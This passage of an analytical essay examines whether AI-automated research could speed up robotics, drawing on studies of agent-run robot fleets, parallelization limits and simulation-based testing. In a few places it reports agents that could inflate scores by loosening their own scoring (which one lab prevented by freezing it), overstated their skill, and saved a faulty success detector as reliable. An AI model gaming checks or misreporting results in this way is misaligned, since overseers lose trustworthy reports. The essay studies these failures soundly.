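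Several of these arguments are weaker for robots. A more efficient learning algorithm lets a chip run more experiments, but it doesn't make a gripper close faster or a bearing wear out sooner. The historical objection is also much weaker, since robot trials have surely not multiplied a hundred million times. The argument about smarter researchers carries over better, because a good engineer can avoid bad designs in any field. Davidson acknowledges that if experiments have to run one after another, the number that fit in a day could limit progress even when computing power is plentiful. Davidson doubts that this would prevent a tenfold speed-up in AI research, but the limit is much clearer for a robot hand that needs several long wear tests in a row.

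The dispute remains open even for software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, co-written with Davidson, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence on whether computing power would hold back progress, and no direct evidence on how far slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, would do so. They consider a software explosion possible, but add that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

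A fast start wouldn't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of a system until another part limits further gains. In their example, a computation has two stages that initially use equal resources. If AI makes one stage 100 times as efficient, the whole computation becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Robotics could have such a spurt if AI rapidly improved control policies until existing robot hands limited further progress.

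### Dividing the work among more researchers

Adding AI researchers, even a million of them, speeds up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. The economist Phil Trammell examines this constraint in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two teams that make the same discovery still produce only one discovery, whereas building a second factory with the same design doubles the number of robots made.

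Trammell's example is a factory that wants to make robots more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, a term that also covers software that coordinates large teams of AI agents.

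In this model, effective research input equals whichever is scarcer: the research inputs themselves or the technology for dividing their work. Once that technology is the scarcer of the two, another million researchers add nothing. In the terms of the constant-elasticity formula, this is like an exponent of minus infinity, the harshest case possible. But the limit moves as parallelization technology improves. What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast it moves:

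1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, extra researchers always find useful work. Progress can then accelerate as much as in standard models, which assume that research can absorb any number of researchers.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

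Trammell thinks automated research will probably still cause a technological explosion, as in the first two cases. But the timing is especially hard to forecast because hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. In the past, it probably kept up because the number of researchers grew slowly, but that could change. In a rough calculation, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that a growing population of AI researchers takes on the easily divided tasks first, so each later addition helps less. Ten million times the research effort then raises annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, a 13-fold increase, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

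Trammell names two limits on splitting AI research into parallel work, and both apply to robotics. First, some experiments have steps that must be done in order, so more chips let a company run more experiments but don't shorten any of them. Second, researchers have to coordinate their plans and learn from each other's results. AI should coordinate better than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same records. That would help a robotics lab use its results, but some of its experiments would still have steps that must be done in order.

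The model's ceiling on research speed isn't permanent, because better tools raise it. Trammell expects that once engineers have better robots, they may be able to redesign and rebuild the factory much faster. This is the best argument against treating today's testing times as fixed, but it is somewhat circular for robotics, because many of those tools are themselves robots or test machines that engineers have to build and test. The first improvements therefore have to come at today's speed, and later ones can come faster if the new tools save more time than they take to develop.

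AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Each copy could become smarter, and Trammell suggests that developers could eventually make copies differ more in how they think than people on a team do. Copies today think too much alike, and a thousand agents that all attribute a fault to the same motor are little better than one, particularly when each wrong guess takes a week of testing to rule out.

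Researchers could measure where extra agents stop helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. A robotics version would also have to vary the number of robots to show whether the agents had run out of ideas or were waiting for a free robot. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues more generally that a laboratory could use millions of hours of AI work and make little progress if its experiments can't keep up with the output.

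### Estimating one technology at a time

A single exponent for all of robotics would hide large differences, such as that between magnetic gears and artificial muscles. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) call for estimates specific to each technology instead. Researchers would define a technology concretely, state what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimate how long development would take. Denain and Ho know of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of a solar power system that abundant robot labor could double in weeks.

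Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can predict what superintelligence would do by estimating what a billion AIs as good as top human experts could do. If those AIs could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the estimate at least identifies what the smarter ones would have to do differently. Engineers have also reasoned correctly about distant technologies. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful predictions to make the point and that the failures might look much worse.

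Such an estimate for robotics could start with a robot hand that has to survive 5,000 hours of use. Suppose developing it takes three rounds, each with the 12-week revision from the first illustration and a wear test of about 30 weeks, for a total of 126 weeks.

| What AI changes | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 126 weeks | 1 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 117 weeks | 1.08 |
| Thinking becomes instant and the first design works | 39 weeks | 3.2 |
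| As above, and a heated test runs 26 times as fast | About 10 weeks | 12 |

The durations are again assumptions, and a heated test wouldn't reveal every kind of wear. But the table shows what people would need to investigate. Faster thinking saves very little on this project, while good predictions about wear could save more than a year. An estimate for a new towel-folding policy would depend on other things, such as the number of trials and the accuracy of simulators.

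### Maximum speed and eventual progress

A cap on research speed doesn't rule out any particular robot. If research can go at most twice as fast as today, 20 years of progress takes at least ten years. Even a small increase in the rate of progress can make a large difference over time. Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years, compared with about 15 times without the increase.

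Other factors limit how much a technology can eventually improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient. A gearbox that delivers 90% of the power it receives can deliver at most a ninth more, however fast the research goes.

Progress may also slow if each advance needs more tests than the last. By the rule of three, confirming a tenfold improvement in reliability takes ten times as many tasks, and so ten times as long with a fixed number of robots. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when thinking can't easily replace experiments, progress on fixed equipment accelerates without limit only if new ideas become easier to find as technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

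But the amount of equipment can grow. If the number of test stations doubles every year and researchers can use them all, the maximum speed of research doubles every year too. After ten years it is about 1,000 times as high, though only for work that robots can do in parallel.

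## AI agents running fleets of real robots

AI agents can already run experiments on real robots for hours at a time. In the best-documented case, going from one robot and one agent to eight of each made the research about 2.5 times as fast, and the robots stood idle for part of the time while the agents read and wrote code. Labs can build more robots, and if robots could do factory work, the number of robots might at first double in a year or two. But nobody has yet shown that robots speed up the making of better robots.

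### How ENPIRE works

*ENPIRE*, which researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley released in June 2026, divides the work into a stage with human help and one without. The system has eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, several cameras, a workstation and its own coding agent.

In the first stage, an agent builds the safety limits, the automatic scoring and the automatic reset for one task. For the scoring, people record a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agent writes a program that tells them apart. To check whether a zip tie is fastened, for example, the program finds the strap and the head in two camera views, because a single view could be misleading. The agent also writes reset programs, such as one that finds a graphics card on a motherboard, pulls it out and carries it back to its starting position. People judge the results and ask for corrections.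 The researchers then freeze these programs, which stops an agent from raising its score by making the scoring more lenient.

In the second stage, each agent has instructions to reach 50 successes in a row. It reads research papers, edits the training code, runs the robot, studies the recordings and tries again. The agents share their code through Git, a standard tool for combining programmers' work, and can copy a change that helped at another station.

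The main tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), inserting pins into four-millimeter holes, seating a graphics card and cutting the tail off a zip tie. The researchers compared three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three solved Push-T in simulation, Codex and Claude Code in about two hours and Kimi Code in about four. Two of the three failed on the real robot. Friction and the block's movement vary between real trials but not in the simulator, so an agent working on the real robot can easily mistake luck for progress.

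*ENPIRE*'s project page gives a success rate of 99%, but this counts a task as done if the robot manages it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy with a success rate of p on each one would reach 99% when

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99

which gives a p of only 44%. Real retries aren't independent, because the robot sees what went wrong and can correct it. The researchers deliberately count such recovery as part of the skill. That makes sense for a pin that misses its hole, but a robot that drops a glass gets no second try. The 99% therefore isn't comparable with success rates from single attempts.

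The project page also charts one pin-insertion run of more than three hours, in which the agents tried over 80 ideas. Keeping the policy close to the demonstrated movements during reinforcement learning raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Most of the later adjustments added about a point or less. The largest gain on the chart, 12.5 points, is labeled "Re-evaluate". If the agents only tested the same policy again, that gain came from measurement noise.

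### Eight times the resources, 2.5 times the speed

Push-T took about five hours with one robot and one agent, and two hours with eight of each. Pin insertion dropped from more than 90 minutes to about 40. But the larger fleet used more robot time in total, about 16 robot-hours for Push-T instead of five.

A lab with eight similar tasks would therefore do better to assign one to each robot. All eight would be finished in about five hours, compared with 16 if the whole fleet worked on one task at a time. The returns from adding robots diminish much more when a lab wants one project to finish sooner than when it has many separate projects.

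Two simple formulas fit the Push-T result but give different predictions for larger fleets. If Amdahl's law holds, about 31% of the work gains nothing from extra stations, so even an unlimited fleet would be only 3.2 times as fast as one station. Alternatively, each doubling of the fleet might make research 36% faster, with no cap, so 64 stations would be about six times as fast as one. The times for one and eight stations aren't enough to tell which formula is more accurate.

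### Why the robots stood idle

Robot utilization, the share of research time a robot spends running experiments, fell as *ENPIRE*'s fleet grew. Robots were idle while agents read logs, wrote code, fixed errors or waited for the language model to respond. Agents in larger teams also spent more time reading about each other's work. The number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) used per minute grew roughly in line with the fleet up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight.

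Hardware wasn't always the limit, and faster agents would have sped up the work without more robots. With the same kind of robot, changes to the agent's software affected how long Codex took to first succeed at a simplified version of Push-T. It took 55 minutes when it could look at images directly, 72 minutes without any images, and 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate program to describe them.

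Some of the idleness probably came from giving each robot its own agent. If several agents shared a robot, one could run a trial while the others were thinking. Each robot would then run more trials, but robot time would become scarce again.

The experiment can't show how many agents a robot could keep busy, because the researchers always increased the numbers of robots and agents together. To find out, they would also have to test eight agents with one robot, and one agent with eight robots.

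The tasks also made robot time look less scarce than it often is. They were short, and for those that required precision, each reset put the robot just before the hardest step. With a ten-minute household chore, the same amount of thinking would take up a smaller share of each cycle. No agent redesigned a part, waited for a supplier or tested a gripper for wear over thousands of hours.

### How long agents wait between trials

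*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven similar systems that followed between mid-September and its own publication in October, though some ran only in simulation.

*PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the wait between physical trials. One agent planned experiments while another wrote the code and ran a two-armed robot. The median wait between a result and the next trial was 3.4 minutes, or 16.9 minutes when a third agent had to approve each program first.

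If each trial took three minutes, the robot would be busy 47% of the time without the reviewer and 15% of the time with it. If the agents spent the whole 3.4 minutes thinking, making them infinitely fast would slightly more than double the number of trials per hour. Any further increase would require faster robots or more of them.

The reviewer may also have slowed progress. In a puzzle that involves stacking disks on a peg, the agents spent 45 hours under review without getting a disk onto the peg. Without the reviewer, they managed it 2.8 hours after their first grasping test. They may have benefited from what they learned in the earlier phase, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reviewer caused the delay. Review can still be worth the wait if a bad program could break the robot.

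The PyRUA-REAL agents took between 1.5 hours, for putting blocks in a bowl, and 45 hours, for Push-T, to reach a first success. ENPIRE's single agent needed about five hours for its version of Push-T, but it started with scoring and reset programs that people had already checked. The PyRUA-REAL agents had to work out even the camera calibration themselves. The tasks weren't identical, but the gap suggests that good preparation by people can save a lot of robot time.

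Agents can also use up robot time by reasoning during a trial. PyRUA-REAL's finished programs run without a language model, and one stacks five blocks and takes the stack apart again in about three minutes. An agent that wrote its code during the task needed 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of reasoning. But some tasks seem to need a language model during the trial. For plugging in a network cable, the fixed program failed in all four attempts, while a version that called GPT-6 Astra between steps succeeded in 10 of 17.

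### Better agents need fewer trials

SEAR, from Luma AI, compared three models on five tasks with real robots. Each model had up to 12 hours per task to write and improve a control program, and also had to learn to reset the scene. On four of the five tasks, practice ended early if the program succeeded ten times in a row, but most runs used the full 12 hours. The researchers then froze the programs and tested them on scenes that a person had set up.

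| Model | Station hours | Attempts, including resets and short probes | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29 | 355 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 597 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49 | 672 | 36% |

Fable 5.1 used the least robot time and got the best result, as one would expect if better thinking can replace some physical tests. Each model had only one practice run per task, so luck may account for part of the difference. The ranking also changed when the models controlled the robot live instead of writing a program in advance. GPT-6 Astra then scored 88% and Fable 5.1 scored 66%, but the median test took 12.8 minutes of robot time instead of 3.8.

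*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) cut physical practice much further. Its agents practiced in simulation first, then had five trials on the real robot, or about ten minutes of robot time per task. A person still reset the scene between trials. The resulting programs succeeded in 26 of 30 tests on stacking plates in a tote, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. The team's own version of ENPIRE, also given five practice trials, succeeded in three of 30. ENPIRE was designed for long runs of automatic trials, so this was a hard test for it, but the gap shows that the number of trials an advance needs can depend heavily on the method.

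The choice of agent also affected the success rate. In a version of the barcode test that replaced the robot with a second simulator, switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra raised success from 67% to 82% with the same number of practice trials.

Running fewer trials helps only if the lab can trust the results, and agents that practice on scenes they reset themselves tend to overestimate their skill. In six of SEAR's practice runs, an agent's program succeeded ten times in a row, but only one of those six programs then succeeded on all ten test scenes, and two succeeded on just four. When Opus 5 practiced Push-T, only 10 of its 64 starting positions required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with six of the ten test scenes.

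Agents also turned single incidents into permanent rules. Fable 5.1 decided that the robot could reach no farther than 49 centimeters, although it could have reached 56 by tilting the gripper. The agent's program failed both test scenes beyond 49 centimeters. In a simulated SEAR run, an agent wrote a faulty success detector, saved it as reliable and reused it in later sessions. Of the 699 successes the detector reported, 91% were wrong. People don't have to reset every scene, but Wang and colleagues recommend setting up the final tests independently of the agent.

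Physical trials can also correct mistakes that don't show up in recorded data. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes an agent that revises the control policy of a motorized endoscope, a flexible camera that doctors insert into the body. One strategy looked good on recorded data but was dangerous when it ran on the robot. The agent used the failed trials to revise the policy, and successful insertions rose from 2 of 21 in the first generation to 17 of 21 in the fourth.

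### Agents that redesign the robot

ENPIRE changed only software, but at least one later system also changes hardware. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), agents designed small machines to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. The agents chose from standard toy-brick parts and motors, and could add a 3D-printed part of their own design. They tested designs in a simulator, and people built the successful ones by hand and ran them on a real course.

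At the two easier levels of difficulty, 73% of the designs that had passed in simulation also worked in reality. The agents then watched videos of the failures and redesigned the machines, and this single round raised the figure to 93%. The result is encouraging for automated hardware research, but the machines only had to cross an obstacle once, not survive months of use.

The revisions were also unusually quick because the parts snap together. People built 135 machines in an estimated 240 hours, including repairs and testing, or about 1.8 hours each. The agents simulated 12,774 different designs. Building all of those at the same rate would take one person about 11 years of full-time work. Faster agents could have produced more designs, but people would still have had to build them.

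### How fast test capacity can grow

Researchers ran large fleets of robots before today's AI agents existed. In Google's arm farms, robot arms practiced grasping for long periods, mostly without people guiding each attempt. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes QT-Opt, a 2018 Google project, as a move from learning on tens of thousands of grasps to large-scale reinforcement learning on real robots. Google's later AutoRT system directed a fleet of mobile robots, but only to collect data for later use. People still designed the experiments in these projects.

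A lab today could buy a fleet of robot arms fairly cheaply. ArmnetBench's two-armed station takes $477 in parts, so 100 stations would cost less than $50,000 before labor and computers. ENPIRE gives no price for its stations, which use more capable arms and a powerful workstation. Humanoids cost much more, at an estimated $30,000 to $150,000 each to make according to Forethought, or $3 million to $15 million for 100.

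At its reported rate of one humanoid an hour, Figure could produce 100 test robots in 100 hours. Finding people to install, supervise and repair them would probably take longer, so production is not the tightest limit on a fleet of that size. It would become the limit if labs wanted fleets that needed a substantial share of the world's robots.

For robots in general, Forethought notes that the most recent doubling in number took six years. It estimates that if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, the number could at first double in about a year, even with today's physical technology. It reaches this figure in two ways:

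1. **Factories that build factories.** US manufacturers have about two dollars of buildings and machines for every dollar of value they add in a year. If they made only more factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate down to a year or less.
2. **Robots that pay for themselves.** An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night with the skill of the best workers could do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories, especially in a hurry, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing paid engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it again to about a year.

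Both calculations assume that factories can turn money into robots without long delays for machine tools, permits or scarce materials. Forethought is also inconsistent about the result, because it later says in the same appendix that the doubling would take "a few years". It cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years, so two years looks like a safer starting estimate than one.

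Growth could then accelerate. Forethought expects the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, as experience makes robots cheaper to build. Forethought also guesses that, even before robots can do factory work, better management, AI advice to workers and people moving from office jobs to manual ones could together raise physical output about tenfold. Test labs might benefit, because some of those workers could build and maintain test stations.

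A larger fleet adds much more capacity than it adds speed to any single project. The table starts with eight stations and assumes that each further doubling makes a project 36% faster, as ENPIRE's Push-T result suggests.

| Time for the fleet to double | Stations after ten years | Speed on one project, compared with eight stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8,192 | 21 times |
| 2 years | 256 | 4.6 times |
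| 6 years | 25 | 1.7 times |

This extrapolates from eight stations to thousands, so the first row is especially speculative. If Amdahl's law fits better, no fleet would be more than about 1.3 times as fast as the eight stations. Better ways of sharing robots among agents could improve both figures. A lab with thousands of separate projects could still use nearly all the extra capacity.

### Do robots help make better robots?

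Forethought expects robots to build factories that build more and better robots. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen disagree in *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*. They point out that a better computer chip helps engineers design the next one, but an Airbus doesn't help build the next aircraft. They think a robot is like the Airbus, because it moves objects but doesn't design or train its successor. They allow one exception, which is that recordings from a fleet can train the next model, but robots can collect those only in real time.

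The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different loops. Forethought's estimate of doubling times is about making more robots, while Selvaraj and Kuosmanen are mainly concerned with making better ones. The Airbus comparison is a weak argument against the first loop, since moving objects around is a large part of assembling a robot. Forethought also imagines many specialized machines that together can make all the parts, so no single robot has to copy itself. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen are right that this loop isn't running today, but they haven't shown that it is impossible.

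In the second loop, recent systems have added to the exception that Selvaraj and Kuosmanen allow, because agents can pass on code and written lessons as well as recordings. After the pin-insertion task, ENPIRE's agents wrote a summary of what had worked, and later agents used it to learn to seat a graphics card. In *PyRUA-REAL*, agents with a library of skills from earlier tasks averaged a 40% success rate on eight new tasks, compared with 21% without the library. One model can also learn from another. On SEAR's hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% without a library, 42% with its own and 61% with one that Opus 5 had written.

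Experience with one task can speed up work on the next, but research accelerates much more if each round also improves the method for making further improvements. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a strict test that requires a robot system to revise its own method of improvement, with each new version achieving more than the previous one from the same starting point and with the same budget. They found no system in the literature that had passed. Luo and colleagues likewise found that robots had improved their behavior and sometimes the way they learn, but that no physical study had isolated a gain from this kind of recursion.

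Those reviews mostly concern software, and Luo and colleagues leave out the automatic design of robot bodies, so the reviews can't show whether robots will one day build robots. For now, the closest thing to a production loop in these laboratories is a robot that resets its own test scene, which gives a technician more time to build other robots.

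## Replacing physical tests with simulation and better reasoning

Simulation can replace some physical tests, but in one careful study on a robot arm it reduced the number of real trials by only 20–25%. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials, and most results for the newest simulators measure something easier. Better reasoning can also reduce the number of tests needed for an advance, though it helps much more with questions about a robot's skill than about how long it will last.

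### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

Few simulators are accurate enough to trust on their own. The difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and on a real robot is called the simulation-to-reality gap. A lab can correct for it by running some trials both ways. Suppose the lab wants to know how often a policy succeeds across thousands of possible starting scenes:

1. It picks 100 scenes at random and runs each one on the robot and in the simulator. The policy succeeds in 50% of the real trials and 60% of the simulated ones.
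2. It runs 10,000 more scenes in the simulator only, and the policy succeeds in 57%.
3. The simulator's success rate was three points higher on the 100 paired scenes than on the larger set, which suggests that those scenes were slightly too easy. The lab therefore lowers the real result.

The corrected estimate is

real average + w × (simulated average over the extra scenes − simulated average over the paired scenes)

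If the weight w is 1, the estimate is 50 + (57 − 60) = 47%. A simulator that overestimates the result by the same amount in every scene does not bias the estimate, because the subtraction cancels the error.

The benefit depends on r, the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same trial. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n paired trials, k extra simulated ones and the best choice of w, the variance of the estimate shrinks by a factor of

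1 − r² × k/(k + n)

With unlimited simulation, this becomes 1 − r². Variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so each real trial then counts as 1/(1 − r²) trials.

| Correlation r | Each real trial counts as | Real trials needed to tell 50% from 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 770 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 578 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 393 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 146 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 75 |

A correlation of 0.9 requires a very accurate simulator. If a policy succeeds half the time both in reality and in simulation, the simulator has to predict 95% of the real outcomes correctly to reach 0.9. Predicting 75% correctly gives a correlation of only 0.5.

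Random variation in real trials also limits the correlation. Suppose such a policy gets the same result 80% of the time when it repeats a trial from the same scene. Even a perfect simulator, averaged over many runs of each scene, would then have a correlation of only 0.77 with single real trials, and each real trial would count as 2.5 trials without the simulator. A lab would still need real trials to confirm that its simulator was perfect before it could rely on simulation alone.

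### Measured savings

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this kind of pairing on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of about 120 objects, each from a single photograph, recreated the cameras and table in simulation, and added hundreds of other simulated objects. For one policy, the paired scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

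The formula would allow savings of 52% and 35%. The method probably fell short of these figures because it always gives the simulator full weight (w = 1) and uses cautious error margins that stay valid for small samples. Badithela and colleagues argue that simpler margins can be too narrow when a lab has only a few dozen pairs.

They tested the second policy from four starting positions, one of which was harder than the others in both reality and simulation. When they left out the hard position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared, although the robot, policy and simulator were the same. The simulator could distinguish the hard position from the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which objects the robot would drop at the easy ones. Simulation may therefore become less useful as policies improve and only subtle failures remain.

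Simulation saved much more in driving. Luo and colleagues' simulator reconstructs scenes that a car has already driven through. Simulated and real values for the car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 simulated events to 138 real ones gave as precise an estimate of the average distance as 807 real events would have given alone. Cars normally avoid hitting anything, so the simulator rarely has to model collisions, the hardest part of the physics. A simulator that predicts the average distance well may still miss rare crashes.

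For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so pairing them did not reduce the number of real tests needed. Luo and colleagues trained a small program to predict the real results from the simulated ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 50 of their 200 pairs, so the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%. The walking policy was trained in the simulator, which shows that a simulator adequate for training can still be nearly useless for measuring how well the robot walks.

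Researchers have also begun to pair real and simulated actions for training. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), a program sets the simulator to each state the real robot visited and repeats the robot's action there. It uses the difference between the two outcomes to correct what the policy learns from simulation.

### Learned world models as test beds

To build a conventional simulator, engineers have to model every object and tune its physics. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. To test a policy, researchers give the world model one real image, and the policy chooses a movement. The model generates the next images, the policy responds to those, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model scores the resulting video.

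In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the success rates of three policies on four tasks in their world model with those on a real robot. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. World models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they tend to show a missed grasp as a successful lift. To counter this, the team also trained ProWorld on simulated recordings in which the gripper was slightly off target and missed. A straight line fitted to the results suggests that a policy that never succeeds in reality would still succeed about 11% of the time in ProWorld, compared with 18% without these recordings. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the world models tested also made tasks easier than they were in reality.

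The 0.95 can't be used in the formula for r, because it compares average success rates rather than individual trials. A world model could get every policy's average right and still be bad at predicting which trials succeed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out the same limitation in an earlier world model and recommends checks against paired real outcomes. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the policies differ greatly in skill, but researchers often need to know whether today's checkpoint is slightly better than yesterday's.

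*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure, a correlation of 0.983 across six policies and 540 trials. But the paper's model generated each video from the movements the policy had made in the real trial, so the result doesn't show that a lab could have skipped that trial.

In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) let the policies respond to generated images. They trained their world model on 381 hours of table-clearing recordings and tested seven checkpoints. The correlation was 0.984 on the same task and 0.870 on a variant with the objects' destinations swapped. The model can also work backward from its images to the movements that would have produced them. If those movements differ too much from the policy's actual commands, the program ends the trial before the errors build up.

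In 381 hours, a ScaleEvals station could run nearly 8,800 real trials, enough for about 11 comparisons between policies with success rates of 50% and 60%. Recording data just for a world model therefore makes sense only if the lab will test many policies on similar tasks. A world model is much more worthwhile for a lab that can reuse the recordings it already has from training its policies.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator and found less encouraging results. The best correlation with the simulator for success rates was 0.597. The same model's correlation was only 0.348 for failures to carry out a movement properly, so it would be less useful for finding out why a policy fails than for ranking policies.

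*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for one that behaves differently or exploits an error in the simulation. If AI agents try thousands of changes and keep those that score best, they will tend to select changes that exploit such errors. The lab then has to test the selected changes on real robots and keep updating the simulator with the results.

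### Contact, friction and redesigned hands

A finger can push an object but can't pull it, and the equations of motion change whenever the two touch or separate. Abuelsamen cites a rod sliding on rough ground, for which the standard equations have no consistent solution in some positions and more than one in others. Simulators have to approximate, for instance by letting solid objects overlap slightly, and every known method sacrifices some accuracy, robustness or speed.

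Small errors in a simulator's friction values can reverse a result. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 400-gram mug with a force of 5 newtons from each side. The mug weighs 3.9 newtons, so the friction coefficient has to be at least 3.9/10, or 0.39, to hold it. If the simulator uses 0.45 but the real mug is wet and has a coefficient of 0.35, every grasp that works in simulation will fail on the real mug.

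Soft objects are even harder, because a towel can take countless shapes and each one affects the next fold. The ProWorld team lists deformation among its model's remaining weaknesses. Images also show little about how hard a finger is pressing, so the world model in *Physical Canvas* (2026) predicts touch signals as well.

A new fingertip changes the friction, stiffness and shape on which the simulation depends, so the correlation between simulated and real results measured with the old fingertip may no longer hold. A lab would need new paired trials, and probably new recordings too if it uses a learned world model. If 60 pairs give a correlation of 0.9, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.94, so each real trial combined with simulation might provide as much information as three real trials alone, or as much as eight.

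At ScaleEvals' pace, 60 real trials take less than three hours, which is short compared with the weeks it took to make the part. But the lab can't run the trials until the part exists, and checking a simulator's predictions of wear may take months.

### Policies that improved in simulation

A simulator can produce a better policy without predicting every trial. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) raised a real robot hand's average success rate on eight tasks from 37.8% to 89.9% by improving its policy only in simulation. Success rose from 11% to 89% for pouring a ball and from 10% to 80% for picking up a credit card.

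Yu and colleagues started with a policy trained on recordings of people operating the real robot. The policy turns camera data and a set of random numbers into a movement, so different random numbers give different movements. They scanned the real scene, rebuilt it in a simulator and trained a second network to choose the numbers that led to success. The original policy stayed fixed, and the second network could add only a small correction to its movements, so the robot mostly learned to choose better among movements it could already make.

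Without this restriction, the robot learned bad habits in simulation. In a ball-pushing task, the policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's physics. ENPIRE's agents had a related problem, since two of the three that solved Push-T in simulation failed on the real robot.

The restriction also limits what the robot can learn. When Yu and colleagues retrained a bottle-grasping policy on a simulated carrot, its success rate with real carrots rose from 22% to 67%, because some of its bottle grasps were already pinches. A cup-grasping policy failed because it had no such movement to build on. For the tasks that worked, simulation replaced a large amount of physical practice, but the researchers still needed real demonstrations at the start and real trials at the end.

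### Six ways to need fewer experiments

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* suggests several ways a fast, intelligent reasoner could need fewer or quicker tests. Some of these work much better than others for robots.

**Existing data can sometimes replace a new test.** The page's example is general relativity, which explained a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit before the 1919 eclipse provided a new test. An AI could similarly search years of robot recordings for conditions that are common when robots drop mugs, such as a hot motor. This works only for conditions that robots have already met, so recordings can't show how a new fingertip grips. In the endoscope experiment described earlier, a strategy that looked good on recorded data proved dangerous on the robot.

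**A faster test can sometimes replace a slow one.** A lab can test whether a new rubber will hold a wet mug by putting the mug on a sheet of the rubber and tilting it. If the mug stays in place beyond about 21 degrees, the friction coefficient is above the required 0.39. This takes a minute, but it doesn't show whether the rubber will peel off after a month. Faster tests can also be less reliable. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models that generated images in only two computing steps ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots.

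**Running many weak tests** and averaging the results reduces random errors, but not errors that all the tests share. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, 10,000 simulated trials measure the simulated success rate to within one percentage point. But if the simulator overstates the real success rate by ten points, more trials won't correct that. Using different kinds of weak tests helps more, because they are less likely to share the same errors.

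**Testing several changes together can take fewer trials.** Suppose a lab wants to try a softer fingertip, a higher camera, a firmer grip and new training data. Testing each change separately takes 770 trials, or 3,080 in total. The lab could instead divide 770 trials evenly among all 16 combinations. Half the trials would use the softer fingertip and half the old one, so every trial would help measure the fingertip's effect. The same would be true of the other three changes. The saving shrinks if the changes affect each other. For example, a softer fingertip might help only with a firmer grip, which takes more trials to discover.

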